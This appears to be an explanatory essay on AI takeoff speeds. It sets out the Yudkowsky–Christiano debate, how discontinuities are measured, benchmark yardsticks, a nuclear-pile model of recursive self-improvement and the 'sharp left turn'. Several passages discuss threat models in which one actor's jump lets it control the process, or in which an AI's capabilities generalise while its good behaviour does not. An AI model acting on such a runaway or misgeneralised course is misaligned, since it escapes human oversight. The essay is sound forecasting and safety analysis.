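# Continuous or Discontinuous Progress Toward Superhuman AI

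## What is in dispute, and what would count as a jump?

Researchers in AI forecasting and AI safety disagree about whether progress will be continuous or discontinuous as machines approach, and perhaps pass, human intelligence. On the continuous view, each system will be only modestly better than the one before it, so the first superhuman AI will have predecessors that are almost as capable, and anyone who plots the trend will have some idea of what is coming. On the discontinuous view, a single advance will take AI from somewhere below human level to far above it, with little hint from the earlier trend. Researchers call the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it the *takeoff*, and older writing often frames the dispute as one between "slow" and "fast" takeoff. Those terms have caused much confusion, because a takeoff can be fast without containing a jump.

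The best-known holders of the two positions are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend). *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises their debate between 2018 and 2021. Christiano argues that if people can build an impressive thing this year, they could probably have built a slightly less impressive version last year, and that such versions still matter. Yudkowsky points to cases where this reasoning fails. The first atomic bomb did not follow a slightly worse one, and the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew at all, rather than quadrupling the wingspan of one that couldn't. He expects transformative AI to arrive in much the same way, when somebody discovers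 how to make a machine truly intelligent.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less than the slogans suggest. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky grants that progress may look smooth in hindsight, once somebody has found the right quantity to plot, but he thinks that people living through it will be watching other quantities. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast by everyday standards, with the world economy doubling within four years instead of the current twenty-five or so.

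### Jumps, trend breaks and speed

AI Impacts, a research project that studies past technologies for clues about AI, has the most usable definition of a jump. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), a discontinuity occurs when one particular advance pushes a measure of progress substantially above what people would have expected by extrapolating from the past. The size of the jump is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have needed to produce the same improvement, less the years that actually went by:

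size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a measure has been rising by 10 points a year, and a new system arrives six months after the last one and scores 30 points higher. At the old rate, the score would have risen by only 5 points in that time. The other 25 points would have taken another 2.5 years, so this is a jump of 2.5 years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a larger example, in which a measure rising by 2 units a year stands at 600, and five years later a development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, or a 95-year discontinuity.

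Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, it gives zero when a measure stays flat for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once. AI Impacts accepts this result because its researchers are asking whether a development came earlier than the trend implied. Such a development arrives on schedule, even if it startles people at the time.

AI Impacts also reports only jumps of at least ten years, and calls those of a hundred years or more "large". Its catalogue of cases, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), would therefore leave out the 2.5-year jump above. AI Impacts illustrates its definition with a real jump of a bit over five years in the strength of chess programs in 2007, but the catalogue lists no discontinuity in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018, because five years is less than ten. So a measure with no listed discontinuity may still have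 jumped by several years. A ten-year threshold makes sense for bridges and ships, whose records go back centuries, but many AI measures are only a few years old, and a jump of two or three years on those would be very large.

A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with no sudden change in its level. Suppose a measure has been rising by 15 points a year and begins to rise by 30. This is not a jump, because no system scores far above the one before it. But a forecast that extends the old trend will be 15 points too low after one year, 30 points too low after two, and further off each year after that. After a pure jump, the error stays constant. In the earlier example, the new system scores 25 points above the old trend, and if progress then resumes at 10 points a year, later systems stay 25 points above it.

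History has examples of both jumps above a trend and changes in the rate of growth, sometimes in the same event. AI Impacts found that the number of books produced in Western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. In 1956, the British jet Fairey Delta 2 set an airspeed record that was 19 years ahead of trend, and the record then began to climb by 129 miles per hour a year, compared with an earlier average of 16. More recently, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that the length of task AI models can complete grows about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

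A single astonishing model cannot show, on the day of its release, whether it marks a break or a jump, because telling them apart takes several data points. The size of an apparent jump also depends on the time between releases, which is irregular for frontier models (the most capable general models of their day). In the earlier example, the measure's slope doubled from 15 to 30 points a year. If the next system appears a full year after that change, it scores 30 points higher, and the formula returns a jump of one year, although only the slope changed. If a new system appears every month, each gains 2.5 points and registers as a jump of one month, which nobody would notice. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts does not change its estimate of the trend after one surprise, but after two in a row it treats the faster pace as a new trend and starts measuring from there.

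Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, compares fast continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. That forecast doesn't require a jump. AI might also speed up AI research, so that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. AI Impacts points out that such a feedback loop "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step is only a little faster than the last. If the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, though, people watching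 might not care about the difference.

Whether progress is gradual or comes in a jump matters for some purposes, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why. If progress is gradual, it becomes obvious that something enormous is under way before the most dangerous systems exist. Researchers can test AIs slightly below the human level, governments have time to act, and the outcome depends on many companies and states at once. If there is a jump, most people may still think transformative AI is thirty years away on the day it arrives. Safety methods must then work the first time, because researchers can't refine them on weaker systems of the same kind, and whoever makes the jump may control the whole process.

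These consequences do not all depend on the same property. Whether weaker systems exist to learn from depends mostly on continuity. How long people have to study them depends on speed, and fast continuous progress might leave only months. One actor pulling far ahead is the clearest consequence of a jump, but fast continuous progress can also widen a lead. A developer six months ahead of its rivals leads by 5 points when a measure rises by 10 points a year, and by 50 points when it rises by 100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, recommends monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. Checking only whether AI is improving quickly would not distinguish a jump from fast continuous progress.

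### Christiano's test by world output

Earlier definitions classified takeoffs by duration. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. AI Impacts objects that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous, so it is unclear when to start and stop timing one. Christiano proposed a definition that an observer could check, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

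An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and one that doubles in one year grows 100%. The world economy now doubles in twenty-five years, which is a little under 3% a year. So the test is whether the world will get economic warning, in the form of several years of growth far beyond anything it has experienced, before growth becomes faster still. The two definitions also use "slow" differently. A takeoff that passes Christiano's test could easily be over in a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

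The test does not detect jumps in AI capability, as a simple calculation shows. A reply to the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The whole economy first doubles within one year when AI output goes from matching human output to three times as much, which raises the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1% of human output to 100%. That rise nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past double. The four-year doubling therefore comes first, and the takeoff counts as slow.

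If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans do, since the total then goes from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output. Over the preceding four years, AI has added that eighth and normal growth in the human part perhaps another eighth, so the economy has grown by about a quarter. Because there has been no four-year doubling, the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output followed a smooth exponential curve in both cases. The reply puts the dividing line at roughly a threefold increase a year.

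World output can also lag behind the technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI advances gradually but has no major effect on the economy until it is almost transformative, and GDP then rises abruptly. A jump in capability could also fail to produce a jump in output, if law and habit delayed its use for years. The two camps also disagree about whether output is the right thing to watch at all.

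### How the choice of scale makes or removes a jump

Whether progress has jumped, and by how much, depends on the measure and the scale used to plot it. Suppose the best systems scored 80%, 85% and 90% on a test in three successive years, and the next year's system scores 99%. In percentage points, the past rate was 5 a year and the new gain is 9, which is 1.8 years of progress in one year, so the jump is only 0.8 years. The error rate, however, fell from 20% to 10% over two years and then from 10% to 1% in one. If progress is measured in halvings of the error rate, the old trend would have needed more than six and a half years to get from 10% to 1%, so the jump is about 5.6 years. Which scale is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone who needs a system to carry out a hundred steps in a row without a mistake will care far more about the error rate.

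Exponential trends cause the opposite problem. A quantity that doubles every year seems to jump at each new point on a linear scale, but it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For ship size, the result also depended on which curve was used. AI Impacts counted eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships between 1637 and 1876 when it treated progress as linear or exponential. It found none of more than ten years when it used a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential. The giant steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend and 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

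The choice of what to measure matters at least as much. In energy released per unit weight of explosive, nuclear weapons were a jump equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no clear progress at first in energy per unit of cost, though it calls that evidence weak. For AI, the Astral Codex Ten essay on Yudkowsky and Christiano imagines a system whose effective IQ triples every year. Each tripling is an equal step on a logarithmic scale, but in the year the system goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

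Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on what the horizontal axis measures, such as time or training compute. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and developers have raised it steeply from one generation to the next. Tom Davidson's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy uses "effective compute", which adjusts the raw amount for the quality of the algorithms. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. Developers can use it to estimate a larger model's error before building it, though a smooth fall in prediction error need not mean a smooth rise in any particular skill. Suppose a measure gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the leading developers increase compute tenfold every year. If one company increases compute a hundredfold in a year, it will gain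 20 points instead of 10, which is a jump on a graph against time but fits the existing trend on a graph against compute.

This problem has no neutral solution, but there are some safeguards. AI Impacts looks for measures that people cared about and tried to improve, and leaves out those that anyone could construct to contain a jump. It also excludes measures that start from zero, because on such a measure the first scooter of a new brand, for example, would represent infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand. It labels a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it, and careful people can disagree about that.

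### The two main yardsticks and their limits

Much of the recent evidence about AI rests on two measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and Epoch AI created the index because a single benchmark is useful for only a limited time. According to its *Interpreting ECI*, models tend to saturate a benchmark within one to three years, after which it can no longer separate good models from better ones. According to its *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using results from models tested on more than one of them to work out how the benchmarks compare in difficulty.

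The statistics come from educational testing, where item response theory lets examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model *m* gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model is more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark is more difficult if capable models do badly on it. This is circular, but the fit solves for all the capabilities and difficulties together.

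The curve also explains how steady progress can look like a jump on one test. With a slope of 1, a model that moves from one unit below a benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it goes from 27% to 73%. An equal advance from two units above to four units above takes it only from 88% to 98%. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains more generally that a test with questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive to changes in capability near that difficulty and barely registers them elsewhere. A single score will therefore tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even while the underlying capability rises at a constant rate. The ECI should remove much of this distortion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, although the method does not use dates. The paper also presents the method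 as a way to detect rapid accelerations.

That straight line is evidence for continuity, with some qualifications. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the institute fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that it may revisit those anchors as new models and benchmarks come in. The spacing between models also depends on the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same kind of S-curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. The index is weakest at the frontier, where the question of jumps is most pressing. When the best models score close to the maximum on most of the tests, a large gain in capability moves their scores by only a point or two, which chance or a few faulty questions could also do. Because the index combines many benchmarks, a specialised model can lead its own field and still receive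 a low ECI, so a sudden leap in one skill might barely register.

The other yardstick is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR estimates that time for each task in a collection, mostly from software work. It then has a model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. Because horizons have grown exponentially, the natural scale is logarithmic. If horizons had been doubling every six months and a new model had four times the horizon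 of one released six months earlier, that would be a jump of half a year, because the trend would have taken a full year to reach that horizon.

The unit is easier to grasp than an ECI point, but the measurement needs long tasks, which are scarce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and changed or dropped other tasks that were confusing, badly scored or easy to game. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and each shifted somewhat. Soon afterwards, METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data, so the estimate depends on a few successes and failures and on the assumed shape of the curve. A modest improvement and a large jump can then produce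 nearly the same results.

The series also has gaps. METR measures publicly available frontier models, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it may publish a result some time after a model's release or skip a release entirely. If METR skips two models in a row, the result for the third includes the gains of all three, and anyone who compares it with the last measured model without checking the dates will see three small steps as one large one.

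## Could AI capability cross a threshold and run away?

The oldest argument for a jump is that machines might take over the design of better machines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how large the effect would be. An AI that works on improving AI gains some ability, and the process continues only if that gain is large enough to sustain it.

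Another argument, which doesn't depend on self-improvement, is that a system able to learn or reason about anything differs in kind from one that can't, so capability leaps when a system first becomes general. People often conflate this with the self-improvement argument, but either could be right without the other.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky illustrates the first argument with Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built from uranium and graphite in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The effective neutron multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next round of splitting for each neutron in the current one. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Adding uranium raises *k* because each neutron hits more atoms before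 it escapes.

Fermi calculated that the pile would reach *k* = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. After adding the 57th, his team held the reaction down with neutron-absorbing rods, then drew the last rod out in steps. The neutron count rose and levelled off after each step, but after the final twelve inches it kept climbing, as Fermi had predicted, and doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. At that point *k* was 1.0006. Yudkowsky had also told the story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. He argued that the pile behaves completely differently at a *k* of 1.0006 than at 0.9994, though the numbers are almost the same, so anybody who expected 57 layers to act much like 56 would have been in serious trouble.

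The length of a round matters as much as *k*. About 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the rest are prompt, meaning that fission releases them almost immediately. Counting only the prompt neutrons, the pile's *k* was 0.9946, so its growth depended on the delayed ones. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, puts the margin between a useful reactor and an exploding one at about 0.65% in *k*.

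Critical mass explains very little of the jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, attributes the jump to nuclear reactions releasing energy on a far larger scale than chemical ones, with nothing in between, and she sees no obvious equivalent in AI. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the first detonation. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over that period, they would have made around a thousand years of progress a year at the historical rate. The history of the bomb is therefore not evidence that AI has a critical point. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy, only a simple process to start from.

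### What a rising *k* would look like

For AI, let *k* be the number of further improvements that each improvement triggers, and treat all improvements as equal in size. Human researchers make one improvement. It leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and so on, which gives a total of

*S* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

Everything after the first term is *k* times the whole series, so *S* = 1 + *kS*, and therefore

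*S* = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

With *k* at 0.5, one improvement yields two in total, counting itself. At 0.9 it yields ten, at 0.99 a hundred, and at 1 the total has no limit. The same formula gives the pace of progress. If researchers make one improvement a month and *k* stays at 0.9, progress eventually settles at ten improvements a month.

One objection to the threshold argument is that observers would see rapid acceleration before anything ran away, and this arithmetic supports it. Suppose *k* starts at 0.90 and climbs by 0.01 a month. The multiplier doubles from 10 to 20 in the first five months, doubles again in the next two and a half, and reaches 100 after nine months, one month before the threshold. Christiano made the same objection in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, where he argued that AI that is only moderately good at improving itself will come before AI that excels at it. There were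 similar warning signs in Fermi's pile, where the neutron count settled at a higher level each time the rod moved.

People could still misread the warning. Someone who fitted an exponential curve to the first five months would forecast a multiplier of about 35 in the ninth month, but the true figure is 100. The right quantity to plot is the reciprocal of the multiplier, which falls in a straight line from 0.10 towards zero, but nobody would know to plot it without already having the right model.

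The full multiplier also takes time to build up. When *k* is 0.99, reaching half of it takes 69 rounds. If a round takes a day, that is about ten weeks, and the observed pace stays fairly close to the formula until the last weeks before the threshold. If a round takes a month, it is nearly six years, and progress nine months in would be far below a hundred times the human pace. But slow rounds also make crossing the threshold much less dramatic. With monthly rounds and a *k* of 1.01, the pace would take almost six years to double.

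### Could *k* leap?

In 2021, before a conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the 2018 essay. He granted that weaker precursors would exist but disputed how long they would last. He said that an almost critical pile had existed an hour before the critical one. AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might likewise come a month or an hour before AI that is great at it. If *k* in the arithmetic above climbed by 0.01 an hour, the nine months of warning would shrink to nine hours.

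A single discovery might also take *k* straight from 0.5 to 1.1. The multiplier would then go from 2 to unlimited without passing through 10 or 100. This is the most important step in the case for a jump because it removes the warning, but it assumes a discovery of that size. The criticality argument only describes what happens after a large change in *k*, so anyone who expects such a change needs a separate reason, such as one missing skill that holds everything else back.

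AI also differs from the pile in that progress could change *k*, which could help either side. Neutrons don't add uranium, so *k* stayed where Fermi set it. An AI's improvements might include better ways of finding improvements, which would raise *k*, and raise it faster as progress sped up. But they might equally use up the easy discoveries, and then *k* would fall. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* concedes that a program can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, and must invent a new one each time. Yudkowsky thinks it might still make sense to ask what the average *k* is.

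Yudkowsky describes three possible answers. In the "fizzle", *k* is below 1 because each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and self-improvement soon stalls. In the "combustion", which he attributes roughly to Hanson, *k* is slightly above 1, as it has long been for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate without any single system getting far ahead of the others. In the "explosion", *k* is well above 1 and each round of improvement is short. He expects the third, partly because he sees no sign in the evolution of human ancestors that each gain in intelligence took ten times as long as the one before. Those gains came under fairly steady outside pressure from natural selection. If the minds had been improving themselves, he argues, each gain would have brought the next one sooner. A self-improving system should therefore either stall or improve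 very rapidly, with slow, steady progress possible only in a narrow range of cases between the two.

The fossil record is evidence against the most pessimistic view of returns, in which every gain needs vastly more effort than the last. It is much weaker evidence about the returns to AI research, where the methods and obstacles are different, and Yudkowsky admits that it is hard to quantify. In his account, the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last years or seconds.

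In a 2018 assessment for AI Impacts, Grace argued against expecting AI capability to cross a threshold and run away. She reasoned that positive feedback loops are common and very few run fast and far enough to dominate the world, so there would have to be some special reason for a feedback loop in AI to be an exception. She knew of none, but said that quantitative models showing very fast growth would change her view. Davidson's later model, discussed in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, produces a fast but gradual rise in capability.

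The biggest weakness of the criticality argument is that nobody knows *k*. A commenter on the 2008 essay complained that Fermi could predict the layer at which his pile would go critical, whereas Yudkowsky had no model that could make such a prediction. Yudkowsky accepted in 2013 that predictions like Fermi's were probably out of reach for AI. Today, the closest thing to a measurement of *k* is an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* argues that this ignorance should make us more afraid, since people who don't know where a threshold is may cross it by accident. That is a fair argument for caution, but it doesn't make an abrupt crossing any more likely. AI research keeps producing new combinations of search and intelligence, and none has yet set off an intelligence explosion, so Yudkowsky's rule of thumb puts the chance that the next one will at much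 less than half. He thinks it much more likely that one of them eventually will.

### Generality as a threshold

Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, expects the leap to come from generality. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that some team's AI will begin to work well far outside its training conditions, and will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without separate training in each. He calls this a "sharp left turn". His model is humans, who reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. They also did it without rewriting their own brains, so self-improvement could produce such a turn but isn't necessary for one. He worries mainly that the system's good behaviour won't carry over to the new domains along with its abilities.

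Soares thinks that many different tasks teach a learning system the same lessons about how to reason accurately, and that those lessons share a simple logical structure. He thinks a system trained far enough will end up learning them. This is a reasonable explanation of why AI should become general. It explains less about how fast that should happen, because it fits a system learning these lessons gradually over ten generations of models just as well as learning them in one training run.

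Christiano's 2018 essay discusses a similar idea, which it calls a "universality threshold". Given enough time, a universal system would learn by itself to arbitrarily high levels of capability. Christiano argues that the first universal systems will be poor ones, because developers want useful systems and, if universality is extremely useful, will give up speed or accept higher costs to get it early. He therefore rejects the tempting picture of early AI as a handicapped human whose handicap shrinks until, one day, the system becomes universal and takes off. He suspected that people could already build a universal AI that was too slow to be worth having.

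In his 2021 commentary, Yudkowsky called it very plausible that the first universal systems would be weaker than humans, but he denied that this would leave much time before stronger ones arrived. He argued that once a weak general system produces an exciting result, somebody may put a hundred times as much computing power into it, and that Christiano had not shown that the next step would take years. He also pointed out that such a system could have enormous shallow skills from the start, whereas early humans had to acquire theirs slowly. He and Christiano therefore disagreed more about how soon stronger systems would follow than about whether weaker ones would come first.

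Yudkowsky described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality" because it was less intelligent than a chimpanzee but could handle a wide variety of problems expressed in text. He acknowledged that this kind of training fits Christiano's view slightly better than evolution did, but thought researchers might still find a deeper and more general core. GPT-3 shows that AI can become more general gradually, with many systems falling short of human generality, but it doesn't rule out a later threshold.

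The sharp left turn is also hard to test in advance. Soares says he could change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he expects to recognise those thresholds only when he sees them. He thinks most of the early evidence is already in, and admits that sceptics will therefore probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He could be right, but his view gives outsiders little they can check.

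### The human precedent

Both arguments draw on human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and still share most of their genes, yet only humans build nuclear plants, with brains that evolution had shaped for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals. Yudkowsky takes this to show that a small design change can add many abilities at once. Christiano answers that chimpanzees are useless at science because evolution was not selecting for technological ability, and that traits nobody is optimising often change abruptly. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so he argues that it should rise more smoothly. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Yudkowsky said he didn't find it intuitive that the lack of selection for science answered the point about how quickly hominids got better at it. He later called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance,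 since a difference between evolution and AI research doesn't show that AI research will be smooth. Soares added that humans, using machines, sharply outperform other animals even on established measures such as airspeed and altitude.

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's answer into two claims: that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured culture all along, and that AI developers will keep optimising for whatever makes their systems more capable. Ngo gave the first a 50% chance and the second 30%. His doubt about the first rests on the same arithmetic as the pile. If each person copies a skill correctly with probability 0.90, the skill passes through 1 ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 10 people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 0.95 it passes through 20. Culture may therefore have been of little use until copying became reliable, and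 then suddenly very useful, whatever evolution was selecting for. One commenter objected that skills differ in difficulty. People would reliably copy how to catch fish long before they could reliably copy how to build houses, so the number of skills they could pass on might still grow smoothly.

On the second claim, Ngo argued that researchers can overlook a simple improvement for years, or fail to specify the ability they want. Another commenter replied that researchers are still selecting for intelligence, however clumsily, and evolution never did. I find this reply persuasive, but only for qualities that developers can measure and reward. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he regarded the evolution argument as a small part of the question.

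AI Impacts had also found the analogy weak. Humans may owe their success to language and shared knowledge more than to superior individual minds, and an AI that learns from human writing starts with much of that knowledge. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects a later form of the argument, which holds that evolution built a much faster learning process inside humans, so AI training will build one inside the AI.

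### When a threshold gives a jump

Crossing *k* = 1 does not guarantee a jump. Suppose researchers make one improvement a month and *k* is 0.5, so progress runs at 24 improvements a year. One discovery then lifts *k* to 1.1, and the developer releases its next system three months later. If a round takes three days, thirty rounds fit into those three months and yield about 187 improvements. That is 7.8 years of progress at the old rate, so subtracting the three months that passed leaves a jump of about seven and a half years. If a round takes a month, the same discovery yields fewer than 14 improvements, and the jump is under four months, which would look like a trend beginning to bend upwards. If the discovery had lifted *k* only to 0.8, progress would have settled at five improvements a month instead of two, which is a trend break.

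So a jump requires short rounds, and it requires *k* to pass 1 within the interval between one system and the next. Short rounds are possible only if the gains come from better software, or from computing power that the AI already has or can quickly obtain. Yudkowsky states this assumption explicitly and excludes gains that must wait for a new chip factory. He points out that a return of 1.001-fold an hour, continually reinvested, is far better than a hundredfold return once a year, since it compounds to more than 6,000-fold over the year. But if each improvement needs a training run that lasts weeks, growth can't come close to that rate.

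For capability to run away, improvements must also remain easy to find. If the easy improvements in the three-day example ran out after the first 24, the new system would be only nine months ahead of trend, no matter how quickly those 24 came.

The argument that AI capability will run away once systems become fully general rests on different premises. Partly general systems would have to be worth little, or developers would build and sell them first. Developers would also have to reach full generality late, when they already had the computing power to make a general system highly capable. If they reach it early, with a slow and expensive system, narrower programs will still outperform it, and its capability will grow only as fast as developers can improve it or pay for more computing power.

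## Could one missing skill or idea hold back a system that then leaps ahead?

AI's ability to improve itself could rise suddenly if AI already had all but one of the necessary skills and then gained the last. Suppose a job needs ten skills and goes wrong if any of them fails. An AI gets nine of them right 95% of the time and the tenth only 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes the whole job with probability 0.95⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.6%. If the tenth skill then improves to 95%, the probability rises to about 60%, even though the other nine skills haven't changed.

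Economists call skills like these complements, because each is worth more when the others are strong. This explains why the last skill is so valuable, but not why it should arrive all at once. If the other nine skills stay fixed, the AI's success rate at the job is 63% of its success rate at the tenth. If the tenth skill climbs from 1% to 10%, 30%, 60% and 95% over successive releases, success at the job climbs from 0.6% to 6%, 19%, 38% and 60%. The improvement is rapid, but it includes several mediocre systems.

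Developers also have good reason to work on the weak skill early. Raising it from 1% to 2% doubles the system's success rate, while perfecting one of the strong skills raises that rate by only about a twentieth. Grace's 2018 assessment for AI Impacts gives a related example, a gun that becomes worth a hundred times more once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times more to make one, so bullet speed might jump but value for money would barely change. This reasoning assumes that developers know what is missing and can get it through effort.

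People can also supply the missing skill. If a person handles the tenth skill with 95% reliability, the person and the AI together succeed 60% of the time. When the AI later matches the person at that skill, it saves the person's time, but the success rate stays the same.

### Uneven skills

AI Impacts illustrates a similar argument with self-driving cars. By the time such cars are safe enough to drive in all circumstances, they may notice bicycles far better than people do, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly when the cars become common. Likewise, the first AI that can do everything a person can would probably be far better than people at many of those things.

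Grace was unconvinced because the same effect should appear whenever one kind of process replaces another, which happens often, yet large discontinuities are rare. New technology can also help people before it replaces them. Drivers already navigate by computer, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. She conceded that not every ability can help people this way. A computer may be much faster than a person, but a person who is still steering can't benefit from its speed. The case for a leap is therefore strongest for abilities that are useless until the machine can do the whole job.

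In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner expects AI capabilities to remain extremely uneven. If she is right, AI could spend years far ahead of people at most of a job while still needing them for the rest. People would have a long time to observe these partial systems, but filling the last gap would eventually bring a larger gain.

### Automating the last of AI research

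Speed matters most when AI does research on AI. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of the working time in a research project and does its part instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. The project then takes 1 − *f* of the time it used to, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

The speed-up is tenfold when 90% of the work is automated, a hundredfold at 99%, and unlimited at 100%. The formula resembles the one for self-improvement in the nuclear pile example, but it contains no feedback loop and only describes how long the remaining human work takes.

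AI's part takes time too. If AI works *s* times as fast as people, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*)

| Share of the work AI does | AI works instantly | AI is 1,000 times as fast as people | AI is 10 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 91 | 9.2 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 500 | 9.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 1,000 | 10 |

If AI works ten times as fast as people, going from automating 99% of research work to automating all of it barely speeds up research. If AI works a thousand times as fast, the same step makes research eleven times as fast. But even before that step, research would be 91 times as fast as with people alone, so most observers would already have noticed something unusual.

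Economic theory gives some support to the idea that the last step to full automation is special. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* explains a 2019 model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which automating invention leads to rapidly accelerating growth only if the automation is complete. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that even with complete automation, growth can't head towards infinity at a finite date unless the time needed to go round the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero, which slow training runs would prevent.

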